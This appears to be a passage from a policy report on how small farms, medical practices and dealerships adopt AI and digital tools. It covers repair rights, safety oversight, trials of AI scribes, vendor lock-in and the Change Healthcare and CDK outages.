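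Suppose herbicide costs $30 an acre, the cameras save half of it and the vendor charges $5 an acre. The farmer gains $10 an acre. If the equipment adds $15,000 a year to the cost of a sprayer, it breaks even at 1,500 acres a year, which is far more than most small farms spray but well within a contractor's range.

Driverless tractors are less common, and the USDA's 2023 figures do not include them. In January 2022, Deere showed one that can till a field after the farmer starts it from a phone and leaves. Monarch Tractor, a startup, sold a smaller electric tractor for about $89,000 and advertised it as self-driving, but the company warned its staff in late 2025 that it might shut down. A large farm can try such a machine on a few fields, while on a small farm it may be the main tractor.

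A driverless tractor also saves a small farm less money than a large one. A farm that pays drivers $25 an hour for 1,000 hours of fieldwork a year could save up to $25,000. An owner who does the driving, for 200 hours a year, would save time but no wages, and would gain financially only by using those hours for paid work. Some owners would do so, since most US farm households earn more off the farm than on it.

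AI advice is much cheaper to adopt. Farmers Business Network, which sells farm supplies online, released a chatbot called Norm in 2023 that answers questions about crops and chemicals. The USDA's 2025 survey has no separate figure for AI use, but 82 percent of farms had a smartphone, so equipment is not a major barrier.

Most trials of digital advice tested simpler services in developing countries. In 2019 the economists Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach combined several such trials in the journal *Science*. Advice by text message or phone raised yields by about 4 percent and the odds that farmers used recommended inputs by 22 percent. The messages cost so little to send that even a small gain can justify them. These results are only a rough guide to AI advisers, because chatbots can answer follow-up questions but can also give a wrong dose. The gain may also be smaller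 on large US farms that already pay an agronomist.

### The dispute over repair and data

Farming is fragmented, but farmers depend on a few companies for their machines. The Federal Trade Commission and a group of states sued Deere in January 2025 over its control of repairs. The complaint alleged that Deere supplied the only software that could perform all electronic repairs on its equipment, and gave the full version only to its authorized dealers. According to the complaint, farmers therefore had to use those dealers for many repairs, pay more and wait longer.

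Repair delays can hurt small farms more than large ones. When a combine breaks down, a farm with three can keep harvesting with the other two, but a farm with only one has to stop, and rain or hail may damage its crop before a dealer's technician arrives.

Deere and other manufacturers have defended the restrictions mainly by citing safety and pollution. Someone with full access to the software could disable a safety feature or turn off the emissions controls to get more power, and the next owner might not know. Federal law forbids tampering with emissions controls. These are reasons to stop people from changing the software, but most repairs don't require that. A farmer who reads a fault code or pairs a new sensor with the tractor is restoring the machine to its original condition. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency told the National Farmers Union in 2023 that the Clean Air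 Act did not justify blocking independent repairs.

The safety argument is stronger for driverless machines. If a mechanic mounts a camera at the wrong angle, the tractor may fail to detect a person, and nobody is in the cab to notice. Independent mechanics would need the maker's calibration tests as well as its repair tools.

Deere agreed to settle on July 8, 2026, without admitting or denying the allegations. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which the parties filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, requires Deere for ten years to offer farmers and independent repair shops the same repair resources that its dealers have. It covers future products as well as current ones, so it would apply to driverless tractors. Deere could otherwise offer a tool at a price few small farms could pay, so the order requires "fair and reasonable"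 terms, which depend partly on dealers' costs, other manufacturers' prices and what owners can afford.

The order requires Deere to let owners restart a machine that has shut down because of an emissions fault, but only in connection with a repair, and it does not require Deere to break environmental law. Some functions also need the approval of an unnamed company that supplies engines for a few Deere models, so a farmer's access to repairs may depend on a supplier the farmer has never dealt with.

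Deere must share a new repair tool once more than half of its US dealer locations have it. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2026) explains that a tool that widely available is past the experimental stage. Under this rule, Deere can run small trials, but it could also keep a useful AI diagnostic tool at 45 percent of its dealer locations without sharing it. Deere has until December 31, 2026, to release the remaining repair functions. It agreed to comply while the order awaited the judge's signature.

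Lipton (2026), in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair*, reports that advocates welcomed the agreement but questioned why the government had not gone to trial. A trial might have produced a ruling usable against other manufacturers, but it would have taken longer and the government could have lost. FTC chairman Ferguson had voted against filing the lawsuit in 2025, partly because it interrupted settlement talks.

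In a separate class action, Deere agreed to pay $99 million to people who had paid its dealers for repairs to large farm equipment since January 2018. Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a report that this would return 26 to 53 percent of the alleged overcharges, which implies that they total about $190 million to $380 million. *Deere's FTC Settlement Not a 'Decisive Loss'* reports that some opposed the deal. In September 2026, Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026) still described it as a proposal.

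Access to tools doesn't guarantee that farmers will use them. Deere's self-repair service had about a thousand daily users a year after its launch, according to a Wired article that Tsai quotes. Most farms don't repair a tractor every day, so the total number of users could be much higher. If each user needed the service five days a year, there would be about 73,000 users in total, compared with 1.9 million farms. Independent repair shops may matter more to small farms than self-repair, since one shop can spread the cost of the software over many customers.

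The settlement covers repair and leaves a related dispute over data largely to contracts. Modern machines can send planting, spraying and yield records to the manufacturer, which uses them to improve its products, including AI products. Farmers worry about who else sees these records and whether they can move them to another brand. In 2014 the American Farm Bureau Federation and several companies agreed on principles under which farmers own the data from their farms, but the principles are voluntary. Large farms may be able to negotiate their own terms, while small ones usually have to accept the standard contract. If an AI agent needs ten years of field records to give good advice, a farmer will find it harder each season to leave the company that holds them.

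### Contract poultry

Farmers under contract to large companies raise nearly all U.S. meat chickens. In a 2011 USDA survey, about half of these farmers had only one or two companies in their area to work for.

A poultry company can spread a technology quickly through its contracts with growers. For example, it can require new buildings to have sensors that adjust the ventilation automatically, or offer better terms to growers who install them. One decision by the company may then reach hundreds of farms, much as one decision by a railroad can apply across its network.

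The company and the grower may not share the costs and gains fairly. If a new controller costs a grower $40,000 and saves $10,000 a year in feed, the company receives the saving because it owns the feed. The grower recovers the cost only if the contract pays for it. Many contracts pay growers according to how their costs compare with those of other growers who deliver birds at about the same time. A grower who installs the controller first may therefore earn a bonus. Once every grower has one, the ranking is the same as before, but each grower still has to repay the loan for the controller.

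Fast adoption in the poultry industry is therefore weak evidence that the technology is profitable for the farmers using it. A grain farm owner who sees no gain can refuse to buy, but a poultry grower has less choice when he has a large debt on buildings with few other uses and there is no other poultry company nearby.

Central control can help with safety, because company staff visit growers regularly and could check that alarms and backup systems work. A ventilation failure can kill thousands of the company's birds within hours, which gives it a strong reason to test the controls. It has less financial reason to check for hazards to the people working on the farms, because it usually doesn't employ them. A faulty setting sent to every farm could also do much more damage than one grower's mistake.

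### Supervising unattended machines

A driverless tractor typically uses cameras or other sensors to detect obstacles, and when it finds one, it stops and alerts a person by phone. On a large farm, that person may be an employee who watches several machines from an office. On a family farm, it may be the owner, who is repairing a fence at the same time, or the owner's teenage child. Federal child labor rules let parents give their own children farm jobs that are otherwise prohibited as too dangerous.

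Removing the driver from a tractor prevents some deaths, because nobody is in the seat if it rolls over. Tractor rollovers are a leading cause of death on farms, and in 2023 about 20 of every 100,000 workers in farming, forestry and fishing died from injuries at work, compared with 3.5 in all jobs. But a driverless tractor can still hit someone in a field, and people may take more risks near it if they trust it to stop.

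Unlike the owner of a driverless truck, a farmer often has relatives near the machine, which still gives the farmer a strong personal reason to be careful. Hired workers and neighbors depend more on the law for protection.

The law is weakest on small farms. Since 1976 Congress has funded the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) on the condition that it spend no money enforcing its rules on farms that have had no more than ten employees over the past year and have no temporary labor camp. The owner's immediate family doesn't count toward the ten, so a farm with four family members and nine hired workers is exempt, even if it runs several driverless machines. A poultry grower with two employees is also exempt, however large the company that owns the birds.

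The exemption saves small farms the cost of compliance and OSHA the cost of visiting hundreds of thousands of them. It makes more sense for paperwork rules than for rules on heavy machines, since a tractor is as dangerous on a farm with nine workers as on one with eleven. It also usually prevents OSHA from investigating a death on an exempt farm, so a fault in a driverless tractor could injure people on several small farms before federal inspectors noticed a pattern.

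States that run their own workplace safety programs can inspect small farms at their own expense. California goes further by requiring an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment while it is moving. In 2022, the state's safety board rejected Monarch's request to change the rule. Such a rule protects workers on farms of every size but removes most of the savings from a driverless tractor. A narrower rule would require manufacturers to report serious accidents and cases where a machine failed to stop, which would give regulators information about small farms without inspecting each one.

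## The record in small medical practices

The HITECH Act, part of the 2009 economic stimulus law, tried to bring electronic health records (EHRs) to small medical practices by paying doctors to use them and funding local centers to help. Congress modeled the centers on the local advisers who show farmers how to use new methods, whom the federal government has helped pay for since the early twentieth century. AI tools for doctors now depend on EHRs.

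### Electronic records by practice size

In 2008, 42 percent of US office-based physicians kept at least some patient records electronically, according to the government's *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026). Only 17 percent had a system that could also handle basic tasks such as entering orders and showing test results.

When the first subsidy payments went out in 2011, solo doctors were far behind doctors in larger practices in adopting electronic health records (EHRs). *Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Jamoom, Beatty and colleagues, 2012) found that 29 percent of solo doctors had an EHR that year, compared with 60 percent of doctors in two-doctor practices, 62 percent in practices of three to ten and 86 percent in larger ones. It also found a lower rate in physician-owned practices (49 percent) than in academic health centers (69 percent).

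Fixed costs alone don't explain the big gap in EHR adoption between solo and two-doctor practices. A system that costs a practice $40,000 comes to $20,000 per doctor for two doctors and $5,000 for eight. If fixed costs were the whole explanation, eight-doctor practices would also be well ahead of two-doctor ones. Solo doctors may differ in other ways, such as age. Doctors aged 50 and over were less likely to have an EHR, and an owner close to retirement has fewer years to recover the cost.

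A similar gap appeared in 2017, when 53.1 percent of solo doctors could use a computer to identify patients due for preventive or follow-up care, compared with 67 to 70 percent of doctors in each group of larger practices. But *Computerized Capability of Office-Based Physicians to Identify Patients Who Need Preventive Care* found no statistically significant difference by practice size after adjusting for other characteristics.

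Medicare offered subsidies of up to $44,000 per doctor over five years, according to American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016). Clinicians who treated many patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, could instead receive up to $63,750 over six years. Recipients had to use a certified EHR for specified tasks, such as prescribing electronically and checking for drug interactions. From 2015, the government also cut payments to clinicians who didn't take part, according to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program With Health Information Technology Venture Capital Funding*.

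Medicare paid its EHR subsidy per doctor, which favored large practices. If an EHR cost $40,000 per practice plus $10,000 per doctor, a solo doctor who received the full $44,000 subsidy would still be $6,000 short, while a ten-doctor practice would receive up to $440,000 for a system that cost $140,000.

Small practices nevertheless began to catch up. Health Data Management's *EHR Adoption Increasing Among Solo and Small Practices* describes a telephone survey of 270,036 medical sites. In one year, EHR adoption rose from 42.3 to 53.7 percent among single-doctor offices and from 75.9 to 77.5 percent among offices with at least 26 doctors. If the same offices were in business in both years, about 20 percent of the single-doctor offices without an EHR got one, compared with about 7 percent of the largest offices without one. However, some of the increase could have come from paper-based offices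 closing.

By 2024, 95 percent of office-based physicians had some kind of EHR, but solo doctors may still have lagged behind. If they made up 12 percent of these physicians, roughly their share of all doctors in the AMA's 2024 study, the overall rate could be 95 percent even with two in five solo doctors still using paper.

It is also unclear how much of the growth the subsidies caused. EHR use had already doubled from 21 percent in 2004 to 42 percent in 2008. If it had continued along an S-shaped curve through those two points, like the curves Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, with a ceiling of 100 percent, it would have reached 66 percent in 2012 and 77 percent in 2014. It actually reached 72 and 83 percent, so by this rough calculation the subsidies brought adoption forward by only a year or two. But the curve assumes that every doctor would eventually have bought an EHR. If many solo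 doctors would otherwise have kept paper records until they retired, the subsidies may have done more to increase the share of doctors who ever adopted EHRs than to speed up adoption.

### The regional support centers

The government spent more than $700 million on 60 local organizations called Regional Extension Centers. The centers concentrated on primary care practices with fewer than ten clinicians and on clinics that served many poor or rural patients. A center could earn up to $5,000 per clinician, paid in installments as the clinician enrolled, adopted an EHR and met the government's standard for using it.

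Center staff helped practices choose a product, reorganize their work, train employees and protect patient data. Most advisers the evaluators interviewed contacted their practices at least every two weeks. Many centers also brought together doctors who used the same product. This gave isolated owners contact with other users, which is how adoption spreads in epidemic models.

By December 2014, more than 130,000 participants had electronic health records (EHRs), at a cost of about $5,400 each. The American Institutes for Research compared participants with similar doctors who had not enrolled, excluding those who already had an EHR. It found that 89 percent of participants had adopted one, compared with 58 percent of nonparticipants. It also found that 68 percent of participants had received subsidies, compared with 12 percent of nonparticipants.

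These gaps probably overstate how much the centers achieved. The evaluators adjusted for differences between practices and counties but couldn't find out why some doctors had stayed away. A doctor who asks for help choosing an EHR has often already decided to buy one, while some nonparticipants may never have wanted one. Participants were about as likely as other doctors to report trouble with adoption, and less likely to say that EHRs improved patient care. The evaluators suggest this is because the centers brought in more skeptical doctors.

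Only 22 centers had found money to continue after their federal grants. Staff expected most small practices to be unwilling or unable to pay for further help. Temporary support may be enough to install an EHR, but an AI agent's behavior can change with every update, so a practice may need help checking it for as long as it uses the agent.

### Certification as a rule for vendors

The subsidies also let the government regulate software without inspecting every practice. There were about 250,000 physician practices, according to *The impact of county-level factors on meaningful use of electronic health records*. The government authorized organizations to test each vendor's product against a common set of requirements, and it paid subsidies only to doctors who used a certified product. One successful test could therefore cover thousands of practices. This testing was stricter than the self-certification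 used for ELDs.

A certified product can still work badly once a practice installs it. Staff might turn off drug warnings because there are too many, or record an allergy where the software doesn't look for it. The certification program required tests under real conditions, but *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed with real-world hospital implementations* concludes that the program's evaluations after installation were never effective. Center staff also complained about poor products and vendors that ignored them.

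In the official series, 91 percent of office-based physicians used a certified EHR in 2024. NCHS's *2024 National Electronic Health Records Survey public use file national weighted estimates* put the share at 83.6 percent, but another 9.8 percent didn't know whether their EHR was certified, which probably explains most of the difference. Certification can protect patients even when their doctor doesn't know the EHR is certified.

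Since 2025, certified EHRs that come with certain predictive AI tools have also had to give users information about those tools, such as how the developer tested them. In December 2025, the government proposed dropping this requirement as part of a wider deregulatory plan. MGMA (2026), an association of medical practice managers, responded to the plan in February. Even if the requirement survives, it doesn't cover every AI product that a practice buys separately.

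### How an AI scribe writes a note

The best-studied AI tool in doctors' offices is the ambient scribe, which drafts the note for a visit from the conversation. It has relatively little autonomy, because a doctor normally approves the note before anyone relies on it.

The doctor asks the patient's permission and starts recording on a phone or computer. Speech recognition software turns the sound into text and labels the speakers. A language model picks out what seems medically relevant and arranges it under headings such as symptoms, examination, diagnosis and plan. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden and Efficiency* describes the draft as ready almost as soon as the visit ends. The doctor corrects and signs the draft, and it goes into the EHR through a direct connection or by copying and pasting.

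Errors can enter at each step. The software may transcribe "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty", or record a relative's symptom as the patient's. It may transcribe some accents less accurately than others, and *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* treats such bias as a separate research topic. The language model may leave out a symptom or describe a normal heart examination that never took place. It can't include anything the doctor noticed but didn't say aloud. A tired doctor may then sign the note without spotting the mistake, or paste the note into the wrong patient's record.

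Copying and pasting is more likely in practices with uncommon software, because a scribe company has less reason to build a direct connection to a product with few users. Healthcare IT News' *A fragmented EHR market is fueling interoperability divide, says ONC study* reports that 27 percent of physicians used an EHR from a vendor outside the top ten.

### Randomized trials of AI scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) tested two products, Nabla and Microsoft's DAX Copilot, at the University of California, Los Angeles. Between November 2024 and January 2025, researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of the products or to their usual way of writing notes.

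| Measure | Nabla | DAX |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with the scribe | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| Time writing notes, compared with control group | −9.5% | −1.7% (not significant) |
| Burnout and work environment score (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.69 | +2.83 |
| Task load score (0 to 400, lower is better) | −31.7 (not significant) | −39.9 |

EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* reports average time savings of only 23 seconds per note for Nabla and 5 seconds for DAX. But these averages include the many visits in which doctors didn't use the scribe. If all of Nabla's savings came from visits in which doctors used it, it cut writing time in those visits by about a third.

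The improvement in burnout is less certain because the doctors knew whether they had a scribe and reported their own burnout. Doctors with either product reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and there was one mild adverse event. These reports can't include errors that the doctors missed.

Another randomized trial found a larger time saving. Researchers gave clinicians the scribe at different, randomly chosen dates and compared those who had it with those still waiting. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day with no loss of note quality. Exhaustion also fell, and diagnosis codes for billing became more accurate. This appears to be the trial that UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, announced in *New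 research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*.

Studies without random assignment tend to show more impressive results. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* covered 263 clinicians in six health systems and found that the burnout rate fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group, so it is hard to separate the scribe's effect from the tool's novelty or a quieter month. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation took 69.1 percent less time with a scribe in simulated primary care visits, but the visits were not significantly shorter.

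A 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence on time savings as low certainty. Its estimate is compatible with anything from a large saving of time to a moderate loss. It also reports that most of the research covers two products, DAX Copilot and Abridge.

Both randomized trials took place in large academic health systems, and UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* says the results may not apply to other settings. A two-doctor office may have nobody to connect the scribe to its EHR or teach the doctors to use it well. But doctors who pay for a scribe themselves may use it in more than a third of visits, and *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that earlier studies found the clearest benefits among heavy users.

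The choice of product could determine whether a scribe pays for itself. A doctor who writes 4,400 notes a year would save 28 hours with a product that saves 23 seconds per note, but only 6 hours with one that saves 5 seconds. If the doctor's time is worth $150 an hour, those savings come to about $4,200 and $900, so a $1,500 annual subscription would be worth buying only for the first product. A doctor in a small office would struggle to notice a difference of 18 seconds per note, so the choice depends on tests done by someone else.

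### AI use by practice type

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72 percent of physicians used at least one kind of AI tool in their practice, up from 48 percent in 2024. Thirty-nine percent used AI to summarize medical research, and 28 percent used it to document visits, charts or billing codes. The AMA also reports a figure of 81 percent, but this includes physicians who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered.

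The published results don't show AI use by practice size, and only 11 percent of respondents were in solo practice. The closest comparison is by ownership. *Ready for health AI?* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports that 72 percent of employed physicians used AI, compared with 64 percent of those in private practice, and mentions cost as one reason. These rates probably come from the broader measure, since they are far above the 48 percent the AMA now gives for 2024.

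Even so, a gap of eight percentage points is small compared with the gaps in EHR adoption in 2011. A doctor can start using a chatbot in minutes, while switching to an EHR means changing how the whole office works. Like the rates in the business surveys, these rates don't show how heavily doctors use AI.

There is much less evidence on agents. Vendors sell agents that answer calls, book appointments, prepare insurance claims and chase late payments, but their customer numbers rarely show how many small practices use them. The AMA asked physicians about automating insurance approvals, the permission a doctor must get from an insurer before a treatment. Among physicians who considered automation relevant to their practice, about 43 percent already used it or expected to within the year. Automation could mean anything from filling in a form to submitting it and appealing a refusal, so this figure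 isn't an adoption rate for agents.

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which a system made by the startup Doctronic can renew certain routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Patients deal directly with the vendor, so an agent may renew prescriptions for a small practice's patients even though the practice never adopted an agent.

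### Hospital review and the doctor who reads every note

A large health system can review an AI tool in several stages. A committee of doctors, lawyers, and privacy and technology staff decides whether the tool is suitable. Analysts test it on the system's own patient records, a few clinics try it, and staff keep monitoring errors and complaints after the wider launch. UW Health presents its trial as a model for how other health systems can test and introduce AI scribes.

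Many hospitals do less than this. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, about 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models, often ones that came with their EHR. Of those hospitals, 61 percent had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had tested for bias. A hospital's committee also may not review every tool, particularly if a vendor adds AI to software the hospital already owns.

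A small practice usually has no separate institution to vet an AI tool, so it has to rely on the vendor's tests, the EHR company and the doctor's own judgment. In the American Medical Association survey, 88 percent of physicians said it was important that a trusted organization validate an AI tool's safety and effectiveness. Seventy-one percent were concerned about patient privacy with tools their institution had not provided, compared with 42 percent for tools it had.

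Owners might reply that they need less of this oversight because they read every note. The doctor was in the room, knows the patient and can correct a mistake before anyone acts on it. A two-doctor practice also doesn't need a committee to make sure that hundreds of colleagues follow the same procedure. This argument is strong when applied to scribes, because the main safeguard, a doctor reading the note, is the same in an office of any size.

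But hospital doctors are supposed to read their notes too, so the hospital's tests and monitoring are an additional check. Doctors reading a note are more likely to catch a false statement than an omission, because nothing on the page reminds them of the missing symptom. Careful reading also takes time, and a doctor who spent 23 seconds longer on each note than the Nabla users in the UCLA trial would lose the average time saving.

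Small practices also have too few notes to detect some problems. Suppose a scribe makes a serious error in 2 percent of notes, and an update raises this to 4 percent. Two doctors who together write 200 notes a week would go from about four errors to eight. Even without the update, they would have eight or more errors in about one week in 20, so they might not suspect anything. In a system that writes 100,000 notes a week, staff who checked a random sample of 1,000 would find about 40 errors instead of 20. A vendor could run the same check for all its small customers, if they let it use their notes and corrections.

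The reply is much weaker for agents that act without approval. If an agent books an urgent patient for an appointment three weeks away, the doctor may have no draft to read. The practice would need rules about which calls the agent must pass to a person, and someone to review a sample of the rest. Even a qualified person may not act on a warning, as the unresolved red alerts at Penda Health showed.

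### Technology costs and practice sales

If technology costs less per doctor in a large organization, its cost could push small practices to sell. The AMA's 2024 study offers some support for this idea. The AMA asked physicians whose practices had been sold to hospitals, private equity firms or other new owners why the sale had happened. About 65 percent said better access to costly resources was an important reason. Those resources include technology, but also staff, buildings and medical equipment.

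The most common reason for selling a practice was the need to negotiate higher payments from insurers, which about 71 percent called important. About 64 percent cited help with insurers' rules and paperwork. Suppose technology costs a practice $15,000 a year per doctor, and a hospital can negotiate rates 10 percent higher on $500,000 of revenue per doctor. The higher rates would bring in $50,000 per doctor, more than three times what the practice would save if the hospital provided the technology for free. Medicare also pays more for some services in hospital-owned outpatient departments than in independent offices. Some owners sell because they want to retire and can't find a younger doctor to take over.

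The timing also suggests that EHRs were not the main cause of the decline. The share of physicians in small practices had been falling since the 1980s, and most solo doctors still had no EHR in 2011. The share kept falling after EHRs became common, so their cost may have contributed, but several other things also changed in those years.

In a survey of 566 practices with eight or fewer physicians, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Payment incentives, technical support ups HIT use among small primary care practices*, hospital-owned practices used more health IT functions than doctor-owned ones. This could be because practices sold to hospitals to get better technology, or because hospitals bought practices for other reasons and then installed their own systems.

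Independent practices still attract buyers. Veradigm (2026), which sells software to medical practices, surveyed 360 leaders of independent practices in March 2026. More than a third said their practices had received at least four approaches about a sale in two years. The survey left out practices that had already sold to a health system, so it can't show why those owners sold.

AI agents could handle insurers' paperwork cheaply enough that a small practice no longer needs a hospital's billing department, which would remove one reason to sell to a hospital. They would help less with getting higher payment rates, because an insurer can drop a two-doctor practice more easily than the largest hospital system in town.

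## Dependence on shared vendors: outages, lock-in and common errors

An agent that handles insurance claims might make a small medical practice less dependent on a hospital but more dependent on the agent's vendor. An extremely fragmented industry can rely on a highly concentrated group of vendors. If 10,000 equal-sized practices share a market, its HHI is 1. If they all buy from three vendors with 50, 30 and 20 percent of sales, the HHI among the vendors is 3,800.

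Sharing a vendor makes failures happen together, even if it doesn't necessarily make them more common. If each of the 10,000 practices has its own system, and each system is down one day in 100, about 100 practices are down on a typical day. If they all share one equally reliable system, all 10,000 are down together one day in 100. The average number down per day is the same, but when every practice is down at once, none can send urgent patients to a neighbor or borrow a competitor's system, as they could if only 100 were down.

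### Lock-in and standard contracts

Switching vendors costs a small firm money. Its records may be in a format the new product can't read, its staff have to learn the new product and the mistakes it tends to make, and the old contract may still have months to run. If the product is an AI agent, the firm also has to rewrite the agent's instructions, such as which callers it must pass to a nurse, and may lose whatever the old agent had learned from a year of corrections.

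Suppose a two-doctor practice pays $3,000 a year for an agent that answers calls. Switching would take 40 hours of staff time worth $2,000, and the practice would still owe $1,500 on the old contract. If it expects to use the new agent for two years, switching costs $1,750 a year. The current vendor can therefore charge up to $4,750 a year before the practice would save money by switching to an equally good agent at $3,000. Deere's control of repair software gave it a similar hold over farmers who already owned its tractors.

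Small firms are especially exposed to vendor problems because they seldom build AI themselves. Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises*, conclude from earlier research that these firms often rely on vendors, consultants and cloud platforms, and on the owner's personal oversight instead of formal procedures. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, argue that the main thing small firms lack is often an integrator, a person who can connect an agent safely to the firm's work, rather than an AI model. Neither paper reports new data.

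A careful buyer might want three changes to a vendor's standard contract: the right to audit the vendor's tests and security, payment for harm the product causes, and notice before the vendor changes the model. If negotiating these changes takes each side ten hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour, each spends $4,000, which is more than the practice pays the vendor in a year. A health system that pays $3 million a year can justify the same legal bill, and the vendor has much more to lose if the system doesn't sign.

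Liability is the hardest of the three to get because a shared failure produces all the claims at once. A vendor with 50,000 customers paying $3,000 a year each has annual revenue of $150 million. If one fault costs every customer $20,000, full compensation comes to $1 billion. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees, which would leave each customer with about $3,000. Larger customers may negotiate a higher cap, but a vendor that promised everyone full compensation could be unable to pay it.

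A vendor can warn every customer of a model change with one email, but the warning is of little use to a practice that can't test the new version. A large buyer might insist on keeping the old version while its staff run tests, but a vendor has little reason to do that for a two-doctor office. An association of small practices could negotiate for its members and pay for one set of tests, if enough of them used the same product.

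### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, runs the largest US clearinghouse for medical claims. A clearinghouse takes a practice's claims, converts them to the form each insurer requires and sends back notices of payment. According to VOA, Change handled claims from about 5,500 hospitals, 600 laboratories, 33,000 pharmacies and 900,000 physicians.

In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive at the time told the Senate that the attack began on February 12, 2024, when criminals used a stolen login to enter a remote access portal. The portal did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Nine days later, the criminals encrypted Change's systems and demanded a ransom. UnitedHealth cut off Change's data centers to stop the attack from spreading, which also cut off Change's customers. The company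 paid $22 million, according to Fox in *UHG says it's rebuilding Change Healthcare with cloud-based security*.

How long the outage lasted depended on the service and the customer. By March 7, 99 percent of pharmacies could process claims again. On May 1, Witty testified that medical claims across the health system were flowing at near-normal levels, but in late April, 75 percent of respondents to an AMA survey still had trouble submitting claims. Witty's measure included claims that had moved to other clearinghouses. The AMA counted respondents, most of them from small practices, and those who still had trouble were probably more likely to answer. The clearinghouse itself was not back until November, according to KFF Health News' *Change Healthcare's Claims Center Is Back Online Months After Cyberattack* (2024).

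No single figure covers all the losses. HFMA, an association of health care finance managers, cites data on 1,850 hospitals and 250,000 physicians whose claims fell short by $6.3 billion between February 21 and March 9. Providers could submit many of these claims later, so most of this income was probably delayed rather than lost. UnitedHealth lent providers $9.03 billion, and they had repaid nearly two-thirds of it by mid-2025, according to *Providers repay $5.8B in Change Healthcare cyberattack loans* in Becker's Hospital Review.

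A delay can still ruin a small business. If payments stop, a practice with $60,000 in the bank and expenses of $100,000 a month runs out of cash in 18 days. In the American Medical Association's first survey, *Change Healthcare cyberattack impact* (2024), 55 percent of those who answered the question had used personal funds to cover expenses and 31 percent had been unable to make payroll. More than three-quarters of the survey's respondents came from practices with ten or fewer physicians.

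Hospitals lost more money but usually had more resources to cover their losses. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024) found that 94 percent of nearly 1,000 hospitals suffered financially. Of those whose cash flow suffered, almost 60 percent estimated the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. The hospital and physician surveys used different questions, so their results can't be compared to measure the gap between large and small providers. But Witty acknowledged in Congress that smaller providers were taking the longest to recover.

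Emergency aid also missed many smaller organizations. A member of Congress described a physical therapy practice whose owners had mortgaged their home to pay the rent and their six therapists, and whose first loan from UnitedHealth was $70. Witty said the company's estimates were too low because it could not see what practices normally received from other insurers.

Medicare's relief program missed many hospitals that had lost money, because providers had to apply. McDill (2025), in *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program*, reports that 11 percent of hospitals received money, and most of them got more than they had lost. Over 300 hospitals with comparable or worse losses got nothing. These were more likely to be rural and to lack the support of a major health system.

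The outage also tested how easily customers could leave. In the first AMA survey, 48 percent of those who answered had turned to another clearinghouse. In the April survey, the American Medical Association asked about the obstacles to switching:

| Obstacle to switching clearinghouses | Share citing it |
|---|---|
| Time required | 54% |
| Insurers' systems were incompatible or contracts were exclusive | 36% |
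| The practice's own software did not support a switch | 32% |
| Too expensive | 25% |

Some insurers accepted claims only through Change, so a practice could be locked in by contracts it had not signed. One practice that switched reported 9,000 denied claims afterward. Larger organizations also struggled, with 67 percent of hospitals finding it difficult or very difficult to switch.

### CDK Global

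Four months later, criminals attacked CDK Global, whose software runs sales, financing, repairs and accounting at car dealerships. After discovering the attack on June 19, 2024, CDK shut down most of its systems, and some dealerships went back to pen and paper. ArentFox Schiff's *CDK Cyberattack Expected to Cost Car Dealers More than $1 billion* reports that the systems stayed down until July 5 and that about half of US dealerships were struggling to operate.

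*Damages from Malware, Cyberattacks, Software Breakdowns, and Data Theft* (Anderson, Weiss and Gumushian, 2024) estimates that the CDK cyberattack caused dealers $1.02 billion in losses, including earnings from 56,200 lost sales of new vehicles. That averages $68,000 for each of the 15,000 dealers affected. Some buyers probably only delayed their purchases. PYMNTS's *June Auto Sales Reporting Thrown off by CDK Cyberattack* quotes a Cox Automotive analyst who expected dealers to recover any lost June sales in July, although that would not repay them for overtime and interest on unsold cars.

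The outage also hurt large dealer groups. CBT News reports that the six largest publicly traded groups all used CDK for at least part of their business, and that two of them, AutoNation and Sonic Automotive, relied entirely on its main system. Sonic estimated that the outage cut its second-quarter pre-tax income by about $30 million. It has somewhat more than 100 franchised dealerships, so it probably lost over $200,000 per dealership, roughly three or more times the average dealership's loss. Sonic's dealerships may sell more cars than average, so this doesn't show that belonging to a large group made the damage worse. The loss figures also don't show how many single-store owners came close to running out of cash.

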